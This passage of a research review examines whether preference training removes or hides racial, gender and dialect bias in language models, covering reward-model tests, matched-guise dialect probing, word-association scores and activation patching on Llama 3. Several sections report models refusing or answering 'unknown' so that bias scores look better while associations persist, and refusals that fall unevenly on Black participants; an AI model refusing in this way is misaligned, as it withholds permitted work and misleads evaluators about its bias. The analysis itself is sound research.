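A single training run could therefore weaken racial stereotypes and strengthen gender stereotypes under the same penalty. Where the reward model favours the stereotype, a weaker penalty would make the language model more prejudiced. Nobody has yet confirmed this with these reward models, since Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any language models with them. Their percentages measure how often one sentence scored higher than the other, not by how much, so we can't use them to estimate the size of the effect.

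Pretraining may be a source of these preferences too. A reward model's base model family was a better predictor of how well it avoided racial and religious stereotypes than its rank on RewardBench, the standard quality test. An association from pretraining could then reach the finished chatbot through the reward model as well as through the reference policy, and only the reference policy route depends on the KL penalty to preserve it.

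Opposite biases can also cancel out within gender. On Winogender, another of the five models, ArmoRM-8B, gave the female version of a sentence the higher score about as often as the male version. On StereoSet, it favoured gender stereotypes the most of the five, scoring the anti-stereotyped sentence higher in a third of pairs. Both results can hold because a model that scores *she* higher for nurses and *he* higher for mechanics can show no overall preference between the pronouns.

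### Refusals and irrelevant answers

A model can also get a good score by avoiding the question. In one example from BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, a Christian and a Muslim both run from a bombing, and the task is to identify who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the Christian confessed, so a model that always answers "unknown" gets it wrong. Two of the reward models that Yang tested tended to favour "unknown", while one never gave it the highest score.

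Training with a reward model that favours "unknown" would teach a chatbot to decline such questions. Its stereotype score would improve even if it still associated Muslims with bombings, and the refusals would make that association harder to detect. The low rate of gendered words that Bai and colleagues saw in their RLHF models caused a similar difficulty. On a simplified version of BBQ, they found little bias even in models with no bias training, and they suspected the test was flawed.

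StereoSet's irrelevant sentences help test whether a reward model avoids stereotypes by favouring irrelevant text. Four of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied in detail scored a relevant stereotyped sentence above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs, as expected of a model that follows the context. The fifth, InternLM2-7B, avoided stereotypes best but scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56% of pairs. Another model, trained on data designed to reduce bias, did so in 69%. A chatbot trained on such scores might avoid stereotypes partly by changing the subject.

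Even this result depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence, InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant sentence higher in only 13% of pairs. Its preference for anti-stereotyped sentences also disappeared, with the share falling from 59% to 45%. A change of a few percentage points between two stages of training is therefore weak evidence unless it appears under several phrasings of the prompt.

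Most of these tests also use text that names the social group, so they measure overt bias. A model that scores low on them may still be biased when the text only implies someone's group.

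## Dialect prejudice after preference training

Dialect is one of the clearest ways a piece of writing can imply its author's race without naming it. African American English (AAE) has its own consistent rules, such as using *be* to mark a habit in "he be working". Contractors had little reason to notice how a model judged someone who wrote in AAE, so dialect is a good way to test for prejudice that preference training did not remove.

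### Matched-guise probing

In a matched-guise test, listeners hear the same message in two accents or languages and rate the speakers, so a difference in the ratings reflects the listeners' attitudes to the two groups. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They put a tweet in African American English (AAE) into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says ... tends to be", and recorded the probability of next words such as *lazy* and *intelligent*. They then did the same with a translation of the tweet into Standard American English (SAE). For example, one tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

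The association score of a trait $x$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{p(x \mid v(a_i))}{p(x \mid v(s_i))}$$

where $a_i$ and $s_i$ are the AAE and SAE versions of the same tweet, $v$ is the prompt around them, and $n$ is the number of pairs. A positive score means that the model associates the trait more with AAE.

Suppose a model gives *lazy* a probability of 0.4% after one AAE tweet and 0.2% after its translation. The log-ratio is $\log 2$, or 0.69. For a second pair, both probabilities are 0.3%, so the log-ratio is zero. The score is the average, 0.35. If training cut all four probabilities to a tenth of their original values, the score would still be 0.35. A model can therefore become much less likely to call anyone lazy while its measured association between laziness and AAE stays the same.

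Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 such pairs and averaged the scores over several prompts, because small changes in prompt wording can affect the probabilities. They also compared 2,000 tweets in each dialect that were not translations of each other. This comparison is more realistic, since people who write in different dialects often write about different things, but its scores partly reflect topic.

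### Traits, jobs and verdicts

The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had gone through RLHF. The traits came from the Princeton Trilogy and a 2012 study that repeated the exercise. In the Trilogy, a series of studies in 1933, 1951 and 1969, American students chose the adjectives they thought best described various ethnic groups.

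When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4's five strongest associations were *passionate*, *intelligent*, *ambitious*, *artistic* and *brilliant*. They were *suspicious*, *aggressive*, *loud*, *rude* and *ignorant* when the prompt contained African American English (AAE). The models' covert associations resembled the human stereotypes of 1933 more than those of any later year. GPT-3.5's agreement with the stereotypes was 0.47 for 1933 and 0.23 for 2012, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and chance gives about 0.16.

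Hofmann and colleagues found that individual features of AAE, such as the habitual *be*, were enough to evoke the stereotypes, and that texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly. They also tested Appalachian English and text containing random errors, and found that a general bias against departures from standard English did not explain the results.

The dialect also affected how the models made decisions. They associated AAE speakers with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and SAE speakers with jobs that mostly require a degree, such as psychologist and professor. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of SAE speakers. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of SAE speakers.

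One job result fits less well with the idea that RLHF leaves prejudice untouched. Across models, jobs more strongly associated with AAE tended to be less prestigious, but for GPT-3.5 this relation was weak and not statistically significant. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the weak relation to the model's strong association of AAE with music and entertainment, which is itself a stereotype.

### Models with and without human feedback

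The 2024 preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* compares GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of RLHF. Stereotype strength is the average association score of the 1933 stereotypes minus the average score of the other adjectives. Favourability is the average rating of a model's five strongest associations, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

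| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotype strength | 0.135 | −0.119 |
| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotype strength | 0.153 | 0.187 |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racist stereotypes without removing them.

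The statistics support only part of this. Each test used 18 measurements, too few to detect a moderate change. A 95% confidence interval for the change in covert favourability, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about 0.3 points worse to 0.6 points better. That rules out an improvement as large as the 1.27-point overt one, but the tests could easily have missed a smaller improvement. For covert strength, the same calculation gives an interval from a slight fall to a rise of 0.09, which would be an increase of more than half.

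The two models differ in more than human feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues describe the comparison as isolating its effect. OpenAI built this version of GPT-3.5 on a newer base model that had also been trained on a large amount of code, and applied supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Any of these steps could have changed the overt associations.

A gap between overt and covert stereotypes can also arise without RLHF. RoBERTa and T5 were not trained on human feedback, yet their overt associations were more positive than any recorded in the human studies, and their covert ones were more negative. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers filter openly racist text out of the pretraining data but leave in prejudice against dialects. If so, RLHF may widen a gap that pretraining already created.

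The exact solution of the KL-regularised objective suggests how it could do so. Treat the trait word as the model's whole answer. At the optimum, the association score becomes

$$q^*(x) = q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \frac{\Delta r(x)}{\beta} - c$$

$q_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is the score under the reference policy. $\Delta r(x)$ is how much more reward, on average, the answer $x$ gets after the AAE tweet than after the SAE tweet. The constant $c$ comes from rescaling the probabilities and is the same for every trait.

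If a reward model penalises *lazy* equally whoever is speaking, $\Delta r$ is zero. Every trait's score then shifts by the same amount, so *lazy* stays as far above *intelligent* as before, whatever the beta. When a prompt names a race, the reward model may well penalise "Black people are lazy" more than "white people are lazy". If so, the overt association weakens, and a smaller beta weakens it further.

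Feedback that responded to the name of the group but not to the dialect would reproduce the pattern in the table without any difference between a surface and a deeper level.

### Controlled runs on Llama 3 and Mistral

Barnhart and colleagues avoided the main weakness of the GPT-3 comparison by training the models themselves. They applied DPO, RLOO and ORPO to the base version of Llama 3 8B, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and measured the association scores before and after. They also applied DPO to Mistral 7B and to a version of Llama 3 that had first gone through SFT on 100,000 examples, and they tested DPO with other preference data.

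The table shows the average change in score after DPO. A positive number means that traits or jobs became more associated with AAE or, in the overt columns, with Black people. "Matched" refers to translated pairs of tweets and "unmatched" to separate collections.

| Run | Traits, matched | Traits, unmatched | Traits, overt | Jobs, matched | Jobs, unmatched | Jobs, overt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
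| Llama 3 | 0.175 | −0.026 | −0.365 | −0.022 | −0.239 | 0.190 |
| Llama 3, SFT first | 0.053 | 0.044 | −0.032 | 0.077 | 0.081 | −0.025 |
| Llama 3, AAE data | 0.157 | 0.257 | 0.007 | 0.194 | 0.327 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3, half AAE data | 0.106 | 0.143 | −0.091 | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.010 |
| Mistral | 0.044 | −0.028 | −0.116 | 0.097 | −0.075 | 0.027 |

The average change can be near zero even when individual traits change a lot in opposite directions. For unmatched traits in Llama 3, the average change was −0.026, with a reported spread of 0.201. The paper labels the spread a standard deviation in one table and a variance in another. A typical trait's probability ratio changed by about a fifth if 0.201 is a standard deviation, or by more than half if it is a variance.

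These averages also don't show whether prejudice grew, because they combine good and bad traits. Barnhart and colleagues therefore plotted each trait's score against its favourability. In the base version of Llama 3, very bad and very good traits were more associated with AAE and neutral ones with SAE, which made the plot U-shaped. The U shape remained after every training method, and the researchers conclude that RLHF did not meaningfully change the covert biases.

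Their own figures are less reassuring. They report average covert scores for traits of low, medium and high favourability, and for jobs of low, medium and high prestige. Subtracting the high group's score from the low group's gives a simple measure of prejudice. Zero would mean that the dialect made no difference to how favourably the model judged the speaker.

| Model | Bad traits | Good traits | Trait gap | Job gap |
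|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 base | 0.353 | 0.230 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| DPO | 0.551 | 0.238 | 0.313 | 0.432 |
| ORPO | 0.606 | 0.371 | 0.235 | 0.118 |
| RLOO | 0.426 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.110 |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 0.152 | −0.029 | 0.181 | 0.159 |

DPO more than doubled the trait gap and quadrupled the job gap, mostly by making prestigious jobs less likely for AAE speakers. ORPO nearly doubled the trait gap, and RLOO changed little. These figures have no error margins, so the small differences may be noise, but the DPO result is hard to describe as no change. Barnhart and colleagues wrote in the abstract of a 2024 workshop version that RLHF mostly worsened the biases or left them relatively unchanged, which fits these numbers better than the later wording.

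Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own chat version, had far more post-training than any of these runs. Nearly all traits, good and bad, became more associated with SAE. Scores fell by 0.20 for bad traits, 0.12 for neutral ones and 0.26 for good ones, so much of the change was common to all three groups. The gap between bad and good traits ended slightly wider than in the base model. Barnhart and colleagues take the shift towards SAE as a sign that current methods can only change a model's biases substantially by introducing new ones. But a shift that all traits share doesn't favour good traits over bad ones, and the exact solution allows for one through the constant $c$.

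### Earlier fine-tuning and other data

When SFT came before DPO, the average change in Llama 3's scores was smaller in four of the six columns, and the reported spread of the changes was smaller in all six. Barnhart and colleagues say that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that SFT sets a model's opinions and preference training then changes them less. However, the two DPO runs also used different optimisers, and the one after SFT had a batch size of 16 instead of 8. A larger batch means fewer updates from the same data, which could explain some of the difference.

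Mistral's scores changed less than Llama 3's, but Mistral may have learned little from the training, since neither of two reward models scored its answers higher after DPO than before. If so, its results can't be used to judge how learning the preferences in the training data affects prejudice.

Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 for three passes through the data instead of one, and also tried two other preference datasets, including one designed for safety. In nearly every run, less prestigious jobs remained strongly associated with AAE when the tweets were unmatched.

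They also tested whether the prejudice arose because the models had been trained on too little AAE. They used GPT-3.5 to translate 74,806 of Anthropic's examples into the dialect. DPO on these strengthened the association of AAE with traits and jobs in general, including both *stupid* and *brilliant*, which isn't a reduction in prejudice. This result is less surprising given that GPT-3.5 translated whole conversations, so the chosen and rejected answers still differed in the same ways as before. The training data contained more AAE but no comparison between fair and unfair judgements of its speakers.

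### A run without a reference policy

Llama 3 was trained with ORPO, which has no reference policy and therefore no KL penalty to keep the model close to its old associations. The U-shaped pattern still remained, so something other than a KL penalty can preserve it.

The ORPO run also came closest to the split that Hofmann and colleagues describe. When prompts named a race, the base model associated Black people more with bad traits than good ones, by 0.176. After ORPO, it associated them more with good traits, by 0.141. These overt associations improved while the covert gap widened, in a run that used no KL penalty. The overt scores are noisy, though, because they depend on only eight words for racial groups, and this was a single run.

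There are several reasons not to treat the comparison as a clean test of the penalty.

- **The amount of learning:** DPO raised the reward scores of Llama 3's answers by about a quarter as much as Meta's post-training did. ORPO and RLOO barely raised them on one reward model and lowered them on the other. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) found that one-stage methods generally do worse than methods with a separate SFT stage, and Barnhart and colleagues ran ORPO without one.
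- **Training settings:** ORPO's learning rate was ten times DPO's and its batch size was a quarter of DPO's, so the absence of a reference policy was not the only difference.
- **LoRA:** Every run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. This restricts how training can change the model, and could help preserve old associations with or without a KL penalty.
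- **Beta:** The appendix lists learning rates, batch sizes and optimisers, but not beta, so we can't tell how strongly the penalty restrained the DPO and RLOO runs.

The preference data limit the inference further. Few of Anthropic's comparisons would have depended on how a model judged an AAE speaker, so training probably put little pressure on the covert associations, and they could persist with or without the penalty. The ORPO run therefore suggests that the penalty isn't necessary for them to persist, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would preserve them under feedback that did target dialect prejudice.

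*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reviews research showing that reward models often score AAE text lower, so feedback may even increase dialect prejudice. A similar bias could explain why DPO widened the gaps, but so could side effects on prompts unlike the training data. DPO widened both gaps more than ORPO did, even though only DPO uses a reference policy.

### Newer models and side-by-side comparisons

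In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three post-trained models: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. They used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets but asked each model to rate the tweets' content from 1 to 5 on 12 traits.

When the models rated one tweet at a time, they gave the SAE versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Most differences were small to moderate, but they were much larger when a model saw both versions together, as it might when ranking job applicants. In these paired comparisons, DeepSeek-V3 gave the SAE tweets an average articulation score of 3.3 and the AAE tweets 1.8. Its effect sizes were about 52% larger than when it rated the tweets separately.

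Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, which they present as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues. The increase appeared mainly in side-by-side ratings, and with single tweets, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were less biased when the prompt named the dialect. The two studies also measured different things, because Hofmann and colleagues' overt prompts named a race and contained no tweet, whereas Kondapally and colleagues' prompts named a dialect and included the tweet. A model could have learned to speak well of Black people and still react badly to a text labelled as AAE.

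The Llama results warrant extra caution. The model refused about 40% of the requests to rate a single tweet but only 11% of the side-by-side requests, so a comparison of the two settings doesn't cover the same set of answers. Its ratings also varied a lot when the researchers repeated a question.

Kondapally and colleagues then trained on dialect directly, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, again with LoRA, to give each AAE tweet the scores it had given the SAE version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the difference between dialects for about half the traits and increased it for others. Results were also mixed when it rated tweets side by side. A lack of relevant training data is therefore unlikely to be the only reason dialect prejudice persists, although the training set contained only about 1,600 pairs and used the model's own unstable ratings as the correct answers.

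These results show that covert prejudice is still present in some newer aligned models. They can't show whether post-training preserved, reduced or worsened it, because the study included no base models.

### Dialect in the activations

Matched-guise probing measures only the probabilities that a model assigns to the next word, though its name and Hofmann and colleagues' phrase "on a deeper level" can suggest that it looks inside the model. The covert prompts avoid the polite answers that a model gives when someone mentions race, so they can reveal prejudice that a user would otherwise miss, but not where in the network it arises.

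The association score therefore doesn't show whether training changed how the model represents AAE speakers. The same applies to Barnhart and colleagues' results, which also consist entirely of output probabilities.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) goes further and intervenes on the activations of six instruction-tuned models with between 14 and 70 billion parameters. Each model received the start of a tweet and compared two continuations, one in African American English (AAE) and one in Standard American English (SAE). All six tended to prefer SAE even when the tweet had begun in AAE.

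To find a direction in the activations that separated the dialects, the researchers ran 7,000 pairs of texts through each model and, at every layer, averaged the difference between the activations for the AAE and SAE versions. To find the layers that mattered most, they added random noise to the words that marked a text as AAE, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. If restoring a layer made the model favour the AAE continuation again, that layer helped carry information about dialect. Finally, they added the dialect direction to the activations at the four most important layers while the model was running.

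This moved the models towards continuing in the user's own dialect. The improvement was about twice that of the best alternative and required no further training. The activations of these aligned models therefore contain information about dialect that later layers can use.

That is weaker than showing that the prejudice survives in the activations. A model has to recognise AAE to reply in it, and preferring to write in SAE is different from associating AAE speakers with laziness. The experiment also had no base models for comparison. Researchers could adapt it by running a base model and its aligned version on the same SAE tweets, adding each model's dialect direction, and measuring how much more likely *lazy* becomes. If the effect were equally large in both, post-training would probably have left the connection between the dialect and the stereotype in place.

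## Racial word associations in Llama 3

*Black* and *white* can refer to groups of people or to colours, and a text may not make clear which is meant. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that aligned versions of Meta's Llama 3 were more likely than the base versions to treat the two words as colours, and also more likely to pair *black* with unpleasant words. Unlike the researchers in the dialect studies, they examined the internals of a base model and its aligned version.

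### A word association test for chatbots

Psychologists use the Implicit Association Test to measure associations that people may not admit to. Participants sort words and pictures with two keys, each standing for two categories. They typically respond faster when *black* shares a key with *unpleasant* than when it shares one with *pleasant*.

Chatbots have no comparable reaction time, so Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, measured choices instead. (Xuechunzi Bai, who led this work and is also an author of *Aligned but Blind*, is not the Yuntao Bai who led Anthropic's early RLHF study.) Their prompt gives a model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two labels, such as *black* or *white*, after each. The score is

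$$\mathrm{bias} = \frac{N(a, X_a)}{N(a, X_a) + N(a, X_b)} + \frac{N(b, X_b)}{N(b, X_a) + N(b, X_b)} - 1$$

where $N(a, X_a)$ is the number of words from the list $X_a$ that the model gave the label $a$. If $a$ is *black* and $b$ is *white*, $X_a$ contains the unpleasant words and $X_b$ the pleasant ones. A model that follows the stereotype for every word scores 1, and one that always reverses it scores −1.

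In one run, GPT-4 wrote *white* after all eight pleasant words and *black* after all eight unpleasant ones, for a score of 1. Yet it had correctly answered 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ by responding that there wasn't enough information.

Bai and colleagues tested eight aligned models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, two versions of Claude 3, Alpaca 7B and three sizes of Llama 2 Chat) on 21 stereotypes and found biases on 19 of them. The racial biases were the strongest, and larger models tended to be more biased. The models never refused a word association prompt, but they refused about 20% of a related set of decisions, such as which of two candidates should apply for an executive job and which for a secretarial one.

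In GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. However, the model made both choices in a single prompt, so its first answer may have influenced its second.

These results can't show what post-training did, because all eight models had already been through it. They also depended on the choice of words. The strongest racial associations involved the word *black*, and the bias was weaker when the test used names of African origin. The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) replaced the photographs of Black and white faces in the human test with the words *black* and *white*, which, unlike the photographs, a model could easily interpret as colours.

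### Llama 3 before and after post-training

Sun and colleagues compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 70B, which share the same pretraining. They wrote 9,232 prompts in matched pairs. An implicit prompt lists two words, such as *walkman* and *grenade*, and asks the model to label one *black* and the other *white*. The matching explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement that pairs the words with those labels. Other prompts contrast pleasant words with unpleasant ones, or innocence with guilt.

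An unbiased model would reject the explicit stereotypes and score 0%. The implicit prompts force a choice, so an unbiased model would give *black* the negative word half the time.

| Prompt | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit | 64.1% | 91.4% |

Explicit bias nearly disappeared, while implicit bias rose by 27 points. When the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with first names such as DeShawn and Jake, the Instruct model's implicit score was 38.5%, so it gave the negative word to the white name more often than to the Black one. When they told it to treat black and white purely as colours, the score was 93.6%, about the same as without that instruction.

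A sharpening of the model's probabilities, like the one Yuntao Bai and colleagues observed at Anthropic, doesn't alone explain the rise. Sun and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and lowering the temperature never changes which token that is.

Better instruction-following could explain part of the Instruct model's higher score. Base models often handle such instructions badly, and a model that picks labels at random scores 50%. If the base model ignored the meaning of the words on about two thirds of the prompts and otherwise made the same associations as the Instruct model, it would score 64%. Its explicit score is also close to what it would get by answering an agree-or-disagree question at random. Post-training may therefore have made an existing association easier to measure as well as strengthening it.

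### Race or colour inside the network

Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B to find out how the models encoded *black* and *white*. They ran the word association prompts and saved the activations at the two words in every layer. They copied these activations into a second prompt, where the question was whether a placeholder word referred to race or colour. If the saved activations encoded race, the answer "race" should have become more likely.

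Their race-blind score is

$$r_{\mathrm{blind}} = \Delta P_{\mathrm{colour}} - \Delta P_{\mathrm{race}}$$

where each $\Delta P$ is the change in an answer's probability after patching, averaged over the layers. A positive score means that the activations pushed the answer towards colour, and a negative one that they pushed it towards race.

| Source of the activations | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
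| Implicit prompts, *black* and *white* | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Implicit prompts, first names | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Explicit prompts, *black* and *white* | −0.051 | 0.005 |

In the Instruct model, *black* and *white* had almost the same effect whether or not the prompt said they were colours. The layer-by-layer results for the two cases had a correlation of 0.94. First names pushed the answer strongly towards race, so the model could still encode race when the text made it clear.

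Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training gave the model safeguards that suppress stereotypes when it represents race. If the model represents *black* as a colour, these safeguards would stay inactive and it would give the biased answer.

In the aligned Llama 3, the encoding of *black* seems to have moved away from race, and one kind of bias got worse. This is evidence against the style-only account, which predicts that an aligned model encodes a group term much as its base model did. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) presents the more common view that alignment leaves the biased association intact. That view can explain why implicit bias persists, but it doesn't predict a change in how the network encodes *black*.

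The evidence is weakest for the base model. Its scores are close to zero for every source, even for names such as DeShawn, and they are identical with and without the instruction to treat the words as colours. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that the base model represents both meanings about equally. But the base model also had to answer the race-or-colour question, and its scores may be near zero because it was bad at that. Copying the base model's activations into the Instruct model as it answers the question would help to separate these explanations.

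A further test replaced the two-way choice with open-ended descriptions. It used Self-Interpretation of Embeddings (SelfIE), in which a model receives saved activations and describes them. On implicit prompts, the base model produced an average of 96 descriptions related to race and the aligned model 25, a drop of about 74%. On explicit prompts, the number fell from 130 to 52. These results agree with the patching results, but the aligned model wrote its own descriptions, and post-training may have made it less likely to mention race regardless of what its activations contained.

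### Making the model register race

If the aligned model pairs *black* with *grenade* because it doesn't represent race, then making it represent race should reduce the bias. Sun and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct.

They first saved the activations for *black* and *white* from the text "Race: black and white", and copied them into the implicit prompts. Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. It fell most for weapons, from 90% to 57.5%, and least for guilt, from 100% to 82.5%. Copying into early layers worked best, while layers after the eighteenth had little or no effect.

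They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 431 examples written by GPT-4o. Each example pairs a sentence that uses *black* and *white* ambiguously with a reply about race. Implicit bias fell to about 42%, and explicit bias fell as well.

| Layers trained | Implicit bias | Explicit bias | BBQ bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 61.1% | 46.5% |
| 1 to 20 | 42.3% | 11.5% | 26.4% |
| 21 to 32 | 58.7% | 15.1% | 40.7% |

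Training all the layers cut explicit bias to 0.5%, but its effect on implicit bias was less stable. The model trained this way also gave no clear answer to 16.8% of the questions in the explicit and BBQ tests, compared with 3.7% when only the early layers were trained.

The advantage of the early layers is less clear for fine-tuning than for the copied activations. Training the early layers left the model about 8 points below the 50% that an unbiased model would score on the implicit test, and training the late layers left it about 9 points above. The early group also had 20 layers to train, while the late group had only 12.

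The fine-tuning examples taught more than the meanings of "Black" and "white". One reply stated that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently because of corporate bias. A model trained on such replies might learn to bring up discrimination whenever those words appear, which could reduce its measured bias even if its original safeguards played no part.

Copying activations avoids that problem but can disrupt the network, and a disrupted model would also drift towards 50%. A good control would be to copy activations from a text such as "Colour: black and white", which should be about as disruptive without adding information about race.

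### A weak safeguard in the smaller model

The behavioural comparison used the 70B model, but the patching and both interventions used the 8B model. The 8B Instruct model had an explicit bias of 61.1%, compared with 8.1% for the 70B model. Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since larger models tend to be better aligned. They therefore looked for the effects of a safeguard in a model where it was evidently weak.

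Their explanation might hold despite this objection. The 8B model's race-blind score on explicit prompts was 0.005, so even on those prompts it may not have represented race strongly enough to activate the safeguard. The large fall in explicit bias after fine-tuning would fit this, although the fine-tuning examples could also have created a safeguard the model had lacked.

Adding the race activations to the base model would be a more direct test. If the base model's bias fell as much as the Instruct model's did, a safeguard from post-training could not be the reason for the drop.

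### Racial prejudice or colour symbolism

Evidence that the aligned model treats *black* as a colour makes it less certain that its answers reflect racial prejudice. Black has a negative meaning in many English expressions, such as *blacklist* and *black mark*, and white often symbolises innocence. A model could pair *black* with *guilty* because of these associations alone.

Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. That standard is reasonable for judging the harm an answer might do, but an association that meets it doesn't show that post-training strengthened the model's link between Black people and guilt. When tested with first names, the aligned model showed a slight association in the opposite direction, which suggests that post-training did not strengthen the link.

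Other tests with names also find weaker racial bias. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six aligned models to fill two blanks in a sentence, one next to a good attribute and one next to a bad one, from a mixed list of five white and five Black names. The models gave the stereotyped answer 27% to 46% of the time. Picking two different names at random would do so 28% of the time, and picking one name from each group and placing them at random would do so 50% of the time, so the racial results are close to chance. On a similar test of gender and occupation, the models gave the stereotyped answer 73% to 100% of the time.

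In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) found further signs that the double meaning matters. They gave the word association test to newer aligned models with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). Reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.1's average bias score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Reasoning hardly changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

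Across the models, reasoning reduced the association between race and guilt the most and barely changed the association between skin tone and pleasantness. Apsel and Jones suggest that words such as *dark* and *light* have common meanings unrelated to people, while the link between *Black* and guilt is easier to recognise as a stereotype. This fits the idea that some models suppress a stereotype once they recognise it. However, the study included no base models, so it can't show whether post-training made the stereotypes harder to recognise.

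A strict division between race and colour may also be too simple. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) searched three instruction-tuned models for neurons associated with race. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neuron they identified for Black people promoted both the English word *black* and the Chinese word for the colour. Reversing the effect of such neurons changed some biased predictions but left much of the bias in place.

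### Which stage of post-training was responsible?

Like other comparisons of a base model with its Instruct version, this one can't separate the effect of preference optimisation, or of its KL penalty, from the effect of the rest of post-training.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of preference optimisation. They applied DPO directly to the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, using Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and a beta of 0.1, and measured bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell towards zero as training continued. Implicit bias stayed roughly stable, without the rise that Sun and colleagues found.

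These runs fit the style-only account better, at least for the model's answers. The rise in Llama 3 70B may have come from another stage of training, the model's larger size or the use of ambiguous words to test race, whereas Zhao and colleagues used names. As in the dialect experiments, the KL penalty is only one possible reason the implicit bias stayed stable, because Zhao and colleagues also used LoRA and a single value of beta.

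No independent group seems to have repeated the race-or-colour patching on another pair of base and aligned models. Valentin Hofmann, who led the main study of dialect prejudice, also co-wrote *Aligned but Blind*, so the two best-known results on implicit racial bias after alignment come from overlapping teams.

### Safeguards that respond to words

*Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven aligned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, showed no bias when asked about it directly. In a word association test in English and Spanish, however, most of them tended to pair negative words with *transgender* and positive words with *cisgender*. Neither label has a second meaning like that of *black*, which suggests that recognising a group isn't always enough to activate a safeguard. The explanation for Llama 3 therefore can't cover every gap between explicit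 and implicit bias.

Models sometimes show bias on explicit tests too. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested GPT-5.4-mini on decisions such as which of two people should lead a group. It refused 23% of the questions but chose the stereotyped option in every one it answered. On a less direct sentence completion task, it gave the stereotyped answer 57% of the time. The team works at Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security products, and did not compare the models with their base versions.

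Making a model more aware of race can also have drawbacks. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI and Anthropic models play a game in which another participant reported the colour of a chip drawn from one of two urns. The models had to judge how far to trust the report, and only the description of the participant varied. In the case with the widest gap, a model declined to judge a Black participant's reliability in 46% of sessions and a white participant's in 9%, and treated the report as worthless whenever it declined. When the models did judge reliability, they trusted Black participants slightly more.

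These refusals seem to depend on particular words. The models cited race when the description included "Black", but not when it included the Spanish equivalent, *negro*, and never when it included "Indigenous". Warning the models that reports are sometimes inaccurate roughly doubled the refusals. Such a safeguard could miss an ambiguous use of *black*, as Sun and colleagues propose, and still treat people unfairly when it does respond.

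In hiring, researchers have reduced bias by suppressing a model's representation of race, the opposite of what worked in Llama 3. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found that adding realistic details, such as a company's name and culture, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates between racial or gender groups. Neutralising the activation directions that represented race and gender brought the differences below 2.5% in every test. Employers usually want a model's decisions not to depend on an applicant's race, but a model has to detect that race is involved to recognise a racial stereotype.

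## How DPO reduces toxic output inside the network

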